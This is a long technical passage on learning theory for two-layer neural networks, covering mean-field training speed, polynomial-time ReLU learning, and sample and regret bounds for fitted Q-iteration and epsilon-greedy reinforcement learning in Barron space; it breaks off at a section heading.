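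Chizat and Bach's theorem excludes such stopping points under two main conditions. First, V must scale in a regular way. For the ReLU, doubling all the parameters of a neuron multiplies V by four, so a neuron in a direction where V is negative grows exponentially. Second, the starting distribution must be spread widely enough to include neurons near every useful direction. If the distribution then converges, its limit is a global minimum. The theorem does not show that it converges, how fast it would do so, or how many neurons are enough. In Chizat and Bach's simulations, a moderate number of neurons was enough.

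### Slow training outside Barron space

Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, prove that mean-field training can be extremely slow. Let the inputs be uniform on the cube [0, 1]^d, and let R(t) be half the mean squared error on new inputs after training time t. There is a target with values and slope at most 1 for which R(t) does not fall faster than

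t^(−4/(d−2)).

More exactly, t^q R(t) is unbounded for every q > 4/(d − 2). The theorem holds for networks of any width, including infinite, and for any number of samples.

The proof tracks the Barron norm. Let N be the average of a² + |w|² + b² over the neurons. The loss that training reduces falls at a rate equal to the neurons' average squared speed, and it can fall by no more than its initial value R_0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

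√N(t) ≤ √N(0) + √(R_0 t),

so N grows at most in proportion to t. The Barron norm of the network is at most (6 + 4√d)N, so it also grows at most linearly.

The other ingredient is that some functions of bounded slope are far from every function of moderate Barron norm. This follows from the sampling errors noted earlier, which are about n^(−1/d) for functions of slope 1 but only κn^(−1/2) for functions of Barron norm κ. The two errors are equal when n is about κ^(2d/(d−2)), where both are about κ^(−2/(d−2)). Functions of norm κ therefore cannot approximate every function of slope 1 with an L2 error below about this size. Setting κ ∝ t and squaring the error gives the theorem.

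With 10 inputs the exponent is 0.5, so halving the loss multiplies the training time by four. With 100 inputs it is 0.041, and halving the loss multiplies the training time by about 24 million. The target lies outside Barron space, so the weights would have to grow without bound to reach it. Wojtowytsch and E compare this with gradient descent on the one-variable function x^(−α), which has no minimum. There x grows toward infinity, and for α = 0.1 the function's value falls only like t^(−0.048).

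Na and Yang (2025), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, extend the theorem to targets with s continuous derivatives, for s < d/2, and find that the exponent cannot exceed 4s/(d − 2s) in general. Smoother targets raise this limit, but s must grow in proportion to d to keep it from shrinking as the dimension increases. With 100 inputs, the limit is 0.041 for one derivative, 0.5 for ten and 2 for 25. They also prove that for s < d/2, some functions with s continuous derivatives lie outside Barron space.

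### Training speed in experiments

Wojtowytsch and E then trained ReLU networks of 1,500 neurons by full gradient descent on 20,000 inputs from the cube [−1, 1]^d, and measured the error on 100,000 new ones. The dimensions included 30 and 250. The Barron target was

√(3/2) (|x − a| − |x + a|),

where a is a fixed vector with coordinates spread from −1 to 1. The other target replaced each length with a maximum over coordinates,

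√(d/π) (max_i(x_i − a_i) − max_i(−x_i − a_i)),

which is Lipschitz but, like the maximum of three or more coordinates, not a Barron function. Both targets had mean 0, L2 size about 1 and a slope of at most √(6d).

For the Barron target, the loss curves in different dimensions were almost indistinguishable. The loss fell roughly like t^(−1.5) or faster, and somewhat faster in higher dimensions. For the other target, the loss fell clearly more slowly as d increased. In training on the Barron target, the Barron norm and the loss changed rapidly until about t = 7, as neurons that matched the target grew. After that, the norm stayed nearly constant and the neurons mostly changed direction.

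With only 4,000 samples, the results in dimension 30 were similar. In dimension 250, the training loss on the non-Barron target fell quickly while the loss on new inputs rose. The network used there had 378,000 parameters, so it could fit the samples without learning the function.

Another experiment used a single neuron as the target. The trained network's loss fell like t^(−2), with little dependence on d, while the loss of a random feature model of the same width fell much more slowly when d was large. The experiments support the distinction between Barron functions and other functions, but they cover only a few targets and do not include the theorem's worst-case target.

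### From infinite to finite width

A guarantee for infinite width is useful only if a network of practical size follows the same training path. At the start, m random neurons differ from their distribution by a squared error of order 1/m. Under the standard estimate, this error can grow by a factor like e^(Lt), where L bounds how quickly the gradient changes. For L = 1 and t = 20, that factor is about 500 million. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) improves the estimate for problems in which training takes time polynomial in d before it makes progress.

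Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, bound the gap between a network of m neurons and its infinitely wide limit. The bound does not grow with time, provided that the loss R(t) of the infinitely wide network falls fast enough. The integral of √R(t) over all times must be at most of order ln d, which requires a decay faster than t^(−2). If R(t) falls like t^(−c) with c > 2, the squared gap is at most a polynomial in d times m^(−min(1, c/6)). Similar bounds hold for finite samples and finite step sizes. Under the paper's regularity conditions, the numbers of neurons, samples and steps needed to reach a loss of ε are then polynomial in d/ε.

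Glasgow and Bruna assume this decay and check it in simulations, where it often held when the target was a sufficiently smooth distribution of neurons. The condition is demanding. The decay Wojtowytsch and E measured for a single neuron, about t^(−2), is borderline, and their worst-case Lipschitz target fails the condition in every dimension from 4 upward.

Adding random noise to the gradient also keeps a finite network close to its limit at all times. But an accurate result requires small noise, and the training time then typically becomes exponential.

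### Optimization by consensus

De Deyn, Herty and Samaey (2026), in *Mean-Field Model for Two-Layer Neural Networks Trained with Consensus-Based Optimization*, test a training method that uses no gradients. It keeps a population of complete networks and computes a weighted average V of their parameter vectors, weighting a network with training loss R in proportion to e^(−αR). With α = 100, a network with loss 0.10 gets about 148 times the weight of one with loss 0.15. Each network then moves part of the way toward V, with a random perturbation added to keep the search going. The perturbation is larger for parameters farther from V.

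The networks converge to a consensus if the pull toward V is strong enough compared with the noise, and the required strength does not depend on the number of parameters. For large α, the consensus lies near the global minimum if the starting distribution covers that minimum. This guarantee holds in the limit of infinitely many networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, each network has 102,000 parameters, and a finite population covers a space of that dimension very thinly.

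De Deyn and colleagues compared the method with Adam, a widely used variant of stochastic gradient descent, on two test problems. A hybrid that combines steps of both methods converged faster than consensus alone. They also let the width and the number of networks go to infinity and proved that the spread of the population decreases steadily. A shrinking spread does not by itself imply a low loss, since the population can settle on a poor network. Curtis McDonald and Andrew Barron instead sample the weights from a posterior distribution.

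### Guarantees in polynomial time

Polynomial-time guarantees exist for targets with more structure than a small Barron norm. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) considers polynomials in the input's projections onto a few unknown directions. Under generic conditions on the target, training the layers one after the other by gradient descent reaches vanishing error with order d samples and order d² time, which no method can improve on to leading order. The first layer has to stop training at the right intermediate time.

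*Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) assumes that the inputs fall into N groups, each tied to a hidden variable with value 1 or −1, and that the label depends only on these variables. Training time is then nearly linear in d, but the network needs a width of order 2^N because its second layer must be able to represent any function of the N hidden variables. With 10 groups that is about a thousand neurons, and with 50 it is about 10^15.

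Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, make no assumption about the directions of the neurons. The target is

f(x) = β_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + β_m σ(w_m·x),

with positive weights β_i, unit vectors w_i, no thresholds and Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm reaches a relative L2 error of ε with samples and time polynomial in d, m and 1/ε. Earlier algorithms took more than polynomial time in m or in 1/ε, or required the vectors w_i to be well separated.

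The algorithm first removes the linear part of f. Since σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, what remains is a sum of absolute values |w_i·x|. Averages of the labels times certain polynomials in x then give an estimate, up to a constant factor, of the matrix

Σ β_i |w_i·u|^(2p) w_i w_i^T

for a random probe vector u. The power 2p magnifies small differences. If u correlates twice as strongly with w_1 as with the other directions, p = 10 multiplies the relative weight of w_1 by about a million, and the leading eigenvector of the matrix nearly equals w_1. Many probes yield a list of rough candidates for all the neurons that matter. Probes with complex-valued coordinates keep the random error small enough for polynomially many samples.

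Each later round reduces the angle between the candidates and the true directions by a constant factor. The algorithm discards some samples so that the missing part of each direction becomes the hidden direction of a new problem of the same kind. It then tests the new candidates and keeps at most m of them. After O(ln(m/ε)) rounds, a convex regression fits the output weights.

Because the weights are positive, every such sum is a convex function, so the class excludes the tent and the zigzag of Li and colleagues. Positive neurons also cannot cancel, and the total weight is √(2π) times the average label. The orthogonal networks of Goel and colleagues depend on cancellation between positive and negative neurons. The new algorithm uses the labels only through averages of the kind that Goel and colleagues studied, so their lower bound rules out a direct extension to mixed signs. It is an open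 question whether some other algorithm can learn sums with mixed signs in polynomial time, with Gaussian inputs and without thresholds or noise.

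## The fitted Q-iteration bound of 2021

So far, the learner has received its inputs from a fixed distribution and been judged only on its accuracy on that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions determine which inputs it receives next. Long, Han and E (2021) extend the sample bounds for Barron functions to this setting in *An L^2 Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions*. Their bound scales with the number of samples n as n^(−1/4), as in ordinary regression, but it requires strong assumptions about how the environment behaves.

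### States, actions and Q-functions

A controller might heat a building with 100 rooms. Every hour it observes the state x, a list of 100 temperatures, and chooses an action a, which sets the heating to off, low or high. It receives a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher when the rooms are comfortable and fuel use is low. An hour later the building is in a new state x′, which is partly random because people open windows and the weather changes. An episode has H such steps, here 24. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state and step, and the goal is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

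Let r_h(x, a) be the reward at step h. The optimal Q-function Q*_h(x, a) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the controller takes action a in state x and acts optimally afterwards. A controller that knows Q*_h only has to pick the action with the largest value. That largest value is V*_h(x), the value of the state. The two functions satisfy the Bellman equation

Q*_h(x, a) = r_h(x, a) + E[V*_(h+1)(x′)],

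where the average runs over the random next state. The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator T_h, which turns a value function V for step h + 1 into the Q-function T_hV for step h. No reward follows the last step, so V*_(H+1) = 0, and one can compute all the Q-functions by working backward from step H.

A table can hold the Q-function if there are few states. According to Long and Han, coming within ε of the best total reward takes about H³|S||A|/ε² samples, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. With ten temperature levels per room, the building has 10^100 states. Large problems therefore need a function that generalizes between states, such as a neural network.

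Long and colleagues assume that the learner has a simulator, which returns the reward and a random next state for any state, action and step the learner submits. This separates approximating the Q-function from exploring an unknown environment.

### Learning backward from the last step

Fitted Q-iteration turns the backward computation into a series of regression problems. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-based batch mode reinforcement learning*, gave the method its name. Long and colleagues add a path-norm penalty. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1, their version does the following:

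1. Draw n pairs of a state and an action from a sampling distribution ν_h, chosen in advance.
2. Ask the simulator for the reward r and the next state x′ of each pair.
3. Give each pair the label y = r + max Q_(h+1)(x′, a′), where the maximum runs over all actions a′ and Q_(H+1) = 0.
4. Fit the labels with a separate network of m ReLU neurons for each action, minimizing half the mean squared error plus λ times the largest path norm among these networks.
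5. Clip the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can give. This is Q_h.

The final policy takes, at each step, the action with the largest Q_h. The whole procedure uses Hn samples.

At the last step, the labels are just rewards. At every earlier step, each label also includes the value of one random next state, so it is a noisy sample of the target T_hV_(h+1), where V_(h+1)(x) is the maximum of Q_(h+1)(x, a) over the actions. The noise averages to zero, so the usual regression theory applies. Fixing Q_(h+1) before fitting Q_h is important. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) studies problems in which one function f has to serve every step. Minimizing the squared difference between f and labels computed from f then fails even with unlimited data, because the loss also penalizes functions whose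 values vary a lot between the possible next states.

As in regression, the penalty weight does not depend on the norm of the target. Long and colleagues set the weight to λ = 4H√(|A|/n), whereas earlier analyses of fitted Q-iteration restricted the fitted Q-function to a bounded set of functions.

### Distribution mismatch

Suppose Q_h is exact except on a small set of states to which ν_h gives a probability of 1/10,000, and that it is too high by 1 there. Its L2 error under ν_h is 0.01. But the final policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so it may visit exactly these states, and then the average error on the states it visits is 1. This problem, called distribution mismatch, does not arise in ordinary supervised learning, where a predictor's mistakes do not change later inputs.

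Methods for tables and linear models handle the mismatch by making the Q-function accurate at every state. For Barron functions this takes too many samples. Long and colleagues consider the RKHS of ReLU neurons with uniformly distributed directions, for states on the unit sphere. Functions of norm at most 1 in this space also have Barron norm at most 1. No method that uses n exact values of such a function can guarantee a maximum error below the order of n^(−3/(2(d−1))). The paper gives the exponent as −3/(d − 1), which leaves out a square root and makes the bound weaker. With d = 100, halving this error takes 2^66, or about 7 × 10^19, times as many samples.

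They therefore keep the L2 error, which needs far fewer samples, and assume that no policy can depart too far from the sampling distribution. For a given policy, each state-action pair has a ratio between its probability at step h under that policy and its probability under ν_h. The concentration coefficient κ_h is the largest root mean square of this ratio under ν_h over all policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error of any function under any policy is at most κ_h times its L2 error under ν_h. In the example, the ratio is 10,000 on the bad states and 0 elsewhere, so its root mean square is 100. The bound is then 100 × 0.01 = 1, which equals the true average error.

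Long and colleagues assume that all the κ_h are finite and combine them into

κ = (κ_1 + 2κ_2 + … + Hκ_H)/H².

At the first step κ_1 = 1, since the starting distribution is ν_1. If all κ_h are equal, κ is between half their common value and that value.

### Why the Q-functions stay in Barron space

The regression at step h can succeed only if its target T_hV_(h+1) has a moderate Barron norm. It is not obvious that the target meets this condition, because V_(h+1) is a maximum over actions, and the maximum of two Barron functions may not be a Barron function. For instance, if one action has value |x|² and another has value 1, the value of the state is max(|x|², 1), which is not a Barron function because it has a kink along the curved surface |x| = 1.

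Long and colleagues solve this with an assumption about the environment's randomness. For each action a, the reward r_h(x, a) must have a Barron norm of at most B_r as a function of x. The next state must also have a density p_h(x, a, x′) relative to some distribution ρ that does not depend on x. For every fixed x′, this density must have a Barron norm of at most B_p as a function of the present state x. For any function V with values between 0 and H, the Bellman operator then gives

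(T_hV)(x, a) = r_h(x, a) + ∫ V(x′) p_h(x, a, x′) ρ(dx′).

On the right, V never takes the present state x as its argument. It only supplies a number between 0 and H for each x′, by which the integral multiplies the Barron function p_h(·, a, x′). The norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, so the integral has a Barron norm of at most H·B_p, and

‖T_hV‖_B ≤ B_r + H·B_p.

The random transition averages over the kinks in V, so the estimate requires V only to be bounded. It therefore covers the optimal Q-function, the Q-function of every other policy and every target the algorithm can produce.

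The last of these is the hardest to secure in general. In ordinary regression, adding functions to a class can only improve its best approximation to a given target, but in fitted Q-iteration it can do harm, because the Bellman operator must also map every added function back into the class. A single extra function can break this closure, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. The density condition avoids the problem by covering all bounded functions at once. A condition of this kind seems hard to avoid when the learner has only a fixed data set. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several proofs that a class containing the right Q-functions, together with data that cover the environment well, is not enough for efficient learning.

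Long and Han later showed that a similar condition for kernel methods is both sufficient and necessary for the Bellman operator to map every bounded continuous function into the RKHS with a controlled norm. For Barron space, they know only that the density condition is sufficient. *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration* (2022) assumes this closure instead of deriving it from a density.

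### The error of one step

Let e_h be the L2 size, under ν_h, of the difference between the target T_hV_(h+1) and the fitted function Q_h. Write R for 2(B_r + H·B_p), twice the largest possible Barron norm of the target. Then with high probability

e_h² ≤ R²/m + 16H(R + 1)√(|A|/n) + terms of order H²√(ln n/n).

The proof follows the a priori estimate for penalized regression, so only the constants need explaining. The first term is the approximation error for networks of path norm at most R.

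The second term comes from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks can fit random signs. For states on the unit sphere and weights measured by their Euclidean length, networks of path norm R have a complexity of at most 2R/√n, without the factor √(ln d) of the earlier bound for the cube. Each action has its own network, fitted only to the samples with that action. A network with n_a samples contributes 2R√(n_a)/n, and the sum of these contributions is at most 2R√(|A|/n), which it reaches when all actions have equally many samples. Another factor of H enters because the labels and predictions lie between 0 and H, so the loss can change up to H times as fast as the prediction.

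Since R grows in proportion to H, taking square roots gives

e_h of order H (|A|^(1/4) n^(−1/4) + m^(−1/2)),

if we treat B_r and B_p as constants and ignore logarithms.

### From one step to the whole episode

The regression errors accumulate because each Q_h is fitted to labels that contain the errors of Q_(h+1). By the Bellman equation, the gap between Q*_h and Q_h at any state and action is at most the regression error at step h plus the average gap between the maxima of Q*_(h+1) and Q_(h+1) at the next state. The gap between two maxima is at most the largest gap for any single action, so we can bound it by considering a policy that always takes the action on which Q_(h+1) is most wrong. The proof needs κ_(h+1) to cover this policy, which is why the definition of κ_h includes all policies and not just good ones.

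Repeating the argument up to the last step shows that, under any policy, the average gap between Q*_h and Q_h is at most

κ_h e_h + κ_(h+1) e_(h+1) + … + κ_H e_H.

The last step is to convert these gaps into lost reward. By the performance difference lemma, the loss of the learned policy is a sum over the H steps. Each term is the difference in Q*_h between the best action and the action that the policy takes, averaged over the states that the policy visits. The policy takes an action only if its Q_h value is at least that of the best action, so the difference is at most the sum of the gaps between Q*_h and Q_h at the two actions. This gives a factor of 2.

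Adding up all steps, the error e_h appears h times, once for its own decision and once for each earlier decision whose Q-function inherited it. The total loss is at most

2(κ_1e_1 + 2κ_2e_2 + … + Hκ_He_H) ≤ 2κH² · max e_h.

With the bound on e_h, the loss compared with the best policy is of order

κH³ (|A|^(1/4) n^(−1/4) + m^(−1/2)).

The number of state variables d does not appear.

### What the bound costs

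The two terms in the bracket are equal when m is about √(n/|A|). Halving the bound then takes 16 times as many samples and 4 times as many neurons. If κ stays the same, doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by 8. Offsetting this takes 4,096 times as many samples per step and 64 times as many neurons.

The bound grows faster with the number of actions than the factor |A|^(1/4) alone, because κ_h also depends on |A|. Consider a policy that always takes the action that ν_h samples least often. That action has probability at most 1/|A| under ν_h, so the mean squared ratio in the definition of κ_h is at least |A|, and κ_h is at least √|A|. The bound therefore grows at least like |A|^(3/4), and keeping it the same with ten times as many actions takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

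The constants are also large, even in a very easy environment. Suppose the next state is independent of the present state and action, so that the density p_h is the constant 1 and the best action depends only on the immediate reward. Long and colleagues place the states on the unit sphere and use neurons without thresholds. On the sphere, the constant 1 equals |x|, whose norm is then about √(2πd), or 25 for d = 100. Suppose also that H = 10, B_r = 1, there are four actions, and the sampling distributions match the true distribution of states and choose actions uniformly. Then κ_h = 2 from the second step on, the smallest value possible with four actions. If the errors from finite width and finite samples each account for half of the permitted squared error, the theorem requires about 2.5 × 10^20 samples per step and 24 billion neurons per action to guarantee with 99% probability that the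 policy loses at most 1 of a possible total reward of 10.

No environment on the sphere has a smaller B_p than this one, because averaging the density over all next states always gives the constant 1. The bound in this version of the theorem therefore depends on the dimension through B_p, which is at least √(2πd). Neurons with thresholds remove this dependence because they represent the constant with norm 1. Thresholds also allow ReLU networks to approximate every continuous function on the sphere, including functions such as x_1³ that ReLU networks without thresholds cannot approximate. Long and colleagues suggest adding neurons of the form max(z, 0)² instead of thresholds.

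### How close the rate is to optimal

Long and colleagues support the exponent of n with a lower bound for plain regression. Suppose a learner sees n noisy values of a function from the same RKHS as in the bound on the maximum error. Whatever method it uses, its worst-case L2 error is at least of order

n^(−(d+2)/(4d+2)),

and since Barron space contains these functions, the same holds for Barron functions. At d = 100 the exponent is 0.254, so the theorem's n^(−1/4) is nearly the best that the regression steps can achieve. The formula agrees with Parhi and Nowak's optimal rate for the Radon-type space if one replaces their d by d − 1, the dimension of the sphere. The authors expect that a local form of Rademacher complexity, which considers only functions close to the best fit, would basically close the remaining gap.

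Chen and Jiang's bound for fitted Q-iteration falls as n^(−1/2), much faster than the 2021 bound. Their function class is finite, and the number of samples required grows with the logarithm of its size. Such classes are much smaller than a Barron ball, so the two results do not conflict.

The lower bound concerns only n. Long and colleagues leave open whether the factors H³ and |A|^(1/4) can improve.

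### Noise and memory

The density condition is restrictive because a Barron function on the sphere never exceeds its norm. Whatever the present state is, the probability of any set of next states is therefore at most B_p times its probability under ρ. In a deterministic system, ρ must give each next state a probability of at least 1/B_p, so each action can lead to at most B_p different states. The bound of Long and colleagues therefore doesn't cover nontrivial deterministic systems, which include most physical systems without noise and many simulated ones.

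Moderate noise does not keep B_p small in high dimension. In the heated building, suppose the present state and the action determine each room's next temperature to within a tenth of its range, and the rooms can vary independently. Then there are 10^100 present states whose sets of possible next states do not overlap. Each set has probability at least 1/B_p under ρ, and these probabilities add up to at most 1, so B_p is at least 10^100. More generally, B_p is at least the number of mutually exclusive outcomes that different present states can lead to. The dimension-free bound thus applies to environments that carry little information from one step to the next, however many variables describe them.

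Chen and Jiang give a family of problems that fits this description. A robot moves on a small grid and sees only a camera image, which is random but depends on the grid cell. They show that some sampling distribution keeps the ratio of probabilities below the number of cells times the number of actions, which is 100 for 25 cells and four actions. The ratio averages 1 under ν_h, so its mean square is at most 100 and κ_h is at most 10, however many pixels the image has. The density condition also holds with a moderate B_p if a network with limited weights can recognize the cell from the image.

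The failure for deterministic systems comes from the method of proof, not from neural networks. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse, 2025) requires no density. Its theorem applies to infinite-horizon problems with discount factor δ. The next state must be a function of the present state and random noise, and a change in the present state must change the next state by at most η times as much, for some η below 1/δ. If networks of moderate size can approximate this function and the reward, deep networks can approximate the optimal Q-function with a number of parameters polynomial in d and 1/ε. The theorem covers deterministic systems, but it only proves that such networks exist and does not bound the number of samples needed to find them.

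### Coverage and the choice of samples

Some limit on the concentration coefficients is necessary. Chen and Jiang prove this with a tree-shaped environment in which every sequence of H actions leads to its own leaf. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one that gives it slightly more often. Finding that leaf takes a number of samples proportional to |A|^H, even though the learner may choose any sampling distribution and its function class is closed under the Bellman operator. With four actions, there are about a million leaves after ten steps and about 10^12 after 20.

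The requirement that ν_h cover every policy is stronger than some other methods need. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that data covering the optimal policy are enough for problems with finitely many states, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Analyses of fitted Q-iteration still rely on broader conditions. For example, the error bound in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) contains a coverage constant and a term for imperfect closure.

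The learner also has to find suitable sampling distributions. If it knows the distributions ρ in the density condition, it can draw states from their average over the actions and choose actions uniformly. Long and colleagues show that κ is then at most |A|²B_p. Since |A|²B_p bounds the ratio itself, the mean-square argument above shows that κ is at most its square root, |A|√B_p.

In practice ρ is usually unknown. Long and colleagues propose drawing present states uniformly from the sphere and using the next states that the simulator returns. This works if, in the infinitely wide network that represents the density, the positive weights exceed the negative ones by at least some τ > 0 for every x′. But the average output of a ReLU neuron over the sphere is about 1/√(2πd), so the density of the sampled distribution can be smaller than that of ρ by a factor of that order. Sampling this way therefore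 brings the dimension back into the bound on κ, which becomes a multiple of √d · |A|²B_p/τ. The refinement reduces √d to d^(1/4), and both bounds are polynomial in d.

### Many actions and exact training

Because κ_h is at least √|A|, the theorem cannot cover infinitely many actions. Even apart from the proof, choosing the best action from a continuous, high-dimensional set requires finding the maximum of a function from samples, and for Barron functions the bound on the maximum error rules this out without exponentially many samples. *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) avoids the pointwise maximum by searching a restricted set of policies for the one with the highest average Q-value.

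The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the penalized loss at each of the H steps, although no one knows an efficient way to do this for two-layer networks in general. Long and colleagues prove the same rate for a kernel version of their algorithm. The exact minimum can be computed in that version, but the rewards and transition densities must lie in one fixed RKHS.

Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2022), in *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization*, replace exact minimization with a convex problem. If the network is wide enough, a convex program over all activation patterns (the ways to divide the samples into active and inactive) has the same minimum as the original problem. There are usually far too many patterns to list, so the algorithm draws some at random. Gaur and colleagues report that the number of samples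 grows like 1/ε², but their total error also includes a term for the patterns the algorithm misses and another for the limits of the network.

Finally, the simulator lets the learner start from any state. A controller in a real building can only reach a state by acting, so it must explore, and it loses reward while it does. The usual measure of this loss is the regret. Long and colleagues call combining efficient exploration with general function approximation perhaps the most important open problem.

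## The regret bound for ε-greedy exploration of 2022

In online reinforcement learning, the controller of the 100-room building has no simulator. It runs T episodes one after another and improves its policy as it goes. The regret is the reward it loses along the way:

Regret(T) = Σ [V*_1(x_t) − V_1^(π_t)(x_t)], summed over the episodes t = 1, …, T.

Here x_t is the starting state of episode t, V*_1 is the expected total reward of the best policy, and V_1^(π_t) is that of the policy π_t used in episode t. If the best policy earns 20 on an average day and the controller's policy earns 15, that day adds 5 to the regret. When the regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per episode tends to zero.

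Fanghui Liu, Luca Viano and Volkan Cevher proved a regret bound for two-layer networks in *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration*. The bound grows like T^((2K+3)/(2K+4)), where K lies between 1 and H and measures how far ahead random exploration must look. The exponent does not contain the dimension d. Several steps of the published proof do not hold as written, but simple changes recover the rate.

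### Exploring by chance

A controller that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never discover that another action is better. An ε-greedy controller takes that action with probability 1 − ε at each step and a uniformly random action otherwise, so it takes each of the |A| actions with probability at least ε/|A|. Most theoretical algorithms instead add a bonus to the value of unfamiliar states, but this bonus is hard to compute for neural networks.

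In experience replay, the controller stores every transition (state, action, reward and next state) and fits its network to a random sample of the stored transitions. The deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learned to play Atari video games, uses both techniques.

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues resembles DQN but solves each regression exactly instead of taking gradient steps. In episode t it does the following:

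1. Draw a fixed fraction of the past episodes from the store.
2. For h = H, …, 1, fit a network Q_h to the labels r + max Q_(h+1)(x′, a′), as in fitted Q-iteration. The network has m ReLU neurons, a path norm of at most B and outputs between 0 and H.
3. Run one episode with the ε-greedy policy for these Q-functions and store its transitions.

### What the regret consists of

Liu and colleagues put the regret from random actions at εH per episode, or εHT in total. The rest of the regret comes from the greedy policy π, which always takes the action with the highest Q_h.

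This loss depends on the temporal-difference error

Γ_h = T_hV_(h+1) − Q_h,

where V_(h+1) is the maximum of Q_(h+1) over the actions and T_h is the Bellman operator. (T without a subscript is the number of episodes.) Γ_h is positive where Q_h is lower than the reward and the estimated value of the next state imply.

At any state, V_h is at least the Q_h value of the best policy's action. The gap V*_h − V_h is therefore at most Γ_h at that action plus the average gap V*_(h+1) − V_(h+1) at the next state. Repeating this up to the last step bounds V*_1 − V_1 by the sum of the Γ_h along the best policy's path. The same calculation along the greedy policy's path gives V_1 − V_1^π exactly, as minus the sum of the Γ_h there. Adding the two shows that the greedy policy loses at most

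(sum of Γ_h along the best policy's path) − (sum of Γ_h along the greedy policy's path),

with both sums averaged over the random transitions.

Liu and colleagues follow one sampled path of the greedy policy instead of the average, which adds a third term. This term is a martingale, a sum in which each new term has mean zero given the past. It has roughly 2HT terms, each at most of order H, so by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality the sum is at most of order √(H³T). With H = 10 and a million episodes, that is about 32,000, while the largest possible regret is 10 million.

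### A regression on mixed data

Q_h is a network fitted to noisy samples of T_hV_(h+1), so Γ_h is also a regression error. The randomness of the next state adds the same amount to the expected loss of every network, so it cancels when we compare two networks. The mean square of Γ_h is therefore at most the excess loss of Q_h over the best network in the class, plus the squared approximation error.

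The samples in this regression come from different distributions, since the policy changes between episodes. Suppose that the n samples are independent and that sample i has distribution μ_i. Liu and colleagues measure the error under the average distribution

μ̄ = (μ_1 + … + μ_n)/n.

If the controller kept the building warm in half of the episodes and cool in the other half, μ̄ gives warm states and cool states half the weight each.

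The earlier proof with coin tosses still works, because it only swaps each sample with a second draw from that sample's own distribution. McDiarmid's inequality, which turns the bound on the average into a high-probability bound, requires only independence. The earlier bound on the Rademacher complexity of the networks also applies.

The theorem assumes that every target T_hV_(h+1) has a Barron norm of at most R. After t episodes, the squared L2 error under μ̄ is then at most of order HB√(ln(2d)/t) + R²/m. Since Q-functions take values up to H, B and R are of order H. Ignoring logarithms, the L2 error is of order

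H (t^(−1/4) + m^(−1/2)).

This error may be much larger on the states that the best policy visits, which can be rare under μ̄. Liu and colleagues account for this with a factor of (|A|/ε)^(K/2), on the grounds that ε-greedy exploration produces any given sequence of K actions with probability at least (ε/|A|)^K. Summing over H steps and T episodes gives a regret of at most order

(|A|/ε)^(K/2) H² (T^(3/4) + T/√m) + εHT + √(H³T).

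### Balancing exploration against error

A width m of order √T makes the two terms in the second bracket equal. A larger ε reduces the first part of the bound but raises the cost of exploring. Leaving out H and |A|, the two are equal when

ε^(−K/2) T^(3/4) = εT, so ε = T^(−1/(2K+4)),

and the regret is of order T^(1 − 1/(2K+4)) = T^((2K+3)/(2K+4)).

For K = 1 the regret bound is of order T^(5/6), so the average regret falls as T^(−1/6) and halving it takes 2^6 = 64 times as many episodes. For K = 10 the bound is of order T^(23/24), and halving the average takes 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many episodes. For a million episodes, the formula gives an exploration rate ε of 0.1 if K = 1 and 0.56 if K = 10. In the latter case, more than half of all steps would be exploratory.

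For a million episodes, the bound requires a width on the order of 1,000 neurons. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in the NTK regime that requires a width of order T^13 for T episodes, or 10^78 in this case.

The same calculation gives regret of order T^(1 − 2β/(K+2)) for any regression method whose L2 error falls like t^(−β). Two-layer networks have β = 1/4 here. The optimal regression rate for the Radon-type space would raise β only slightly. With 100 inputs and K = 1, it would lower the regret exponent from 0.833 to 0.831.

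Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for deep ReLU networks when the targets lie in a Besov space, a class of functions with α derivatives in an averaged sense that allows isolated spikes and jumps. In this bound β = α/(2α + d), which depends on the input dimension d. The table compares the two results for d = 100, with α = 1 for the Besov result.

| K | Regret exponent, Barron | Episodes to halve average regret | Regret exponent, Besov | Episodes to halve average regret |
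|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 64 times | 0.993 | 10^46 times |
| 3 | 0.900 | 1,024 times | 0.996 | 10^77 times |
| 10 | 0.958 | 17 million times | 0.998 | 10^184 times |

The Besov rate equals the Barron rate when α = d/2, which is 50 derivatives here, and the required widths then also agree up to logarithms. The Besov proof converts an approximation error on the uniform distribution into one on the replayed states, which introduces a constant that depends on their density. Barron's approximation bound holds for every input distribution, so this conversion is unnecessary.

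Liu and colleagues consider their Besov theorem close to practice because DQN had five layers, which is near the logarithm of its 512 neurons (about 6). But the theorem determines only how depth and width grow with T, up to unknown constants, so almost any moderately sized network would be consistent with it.

### What K depends on

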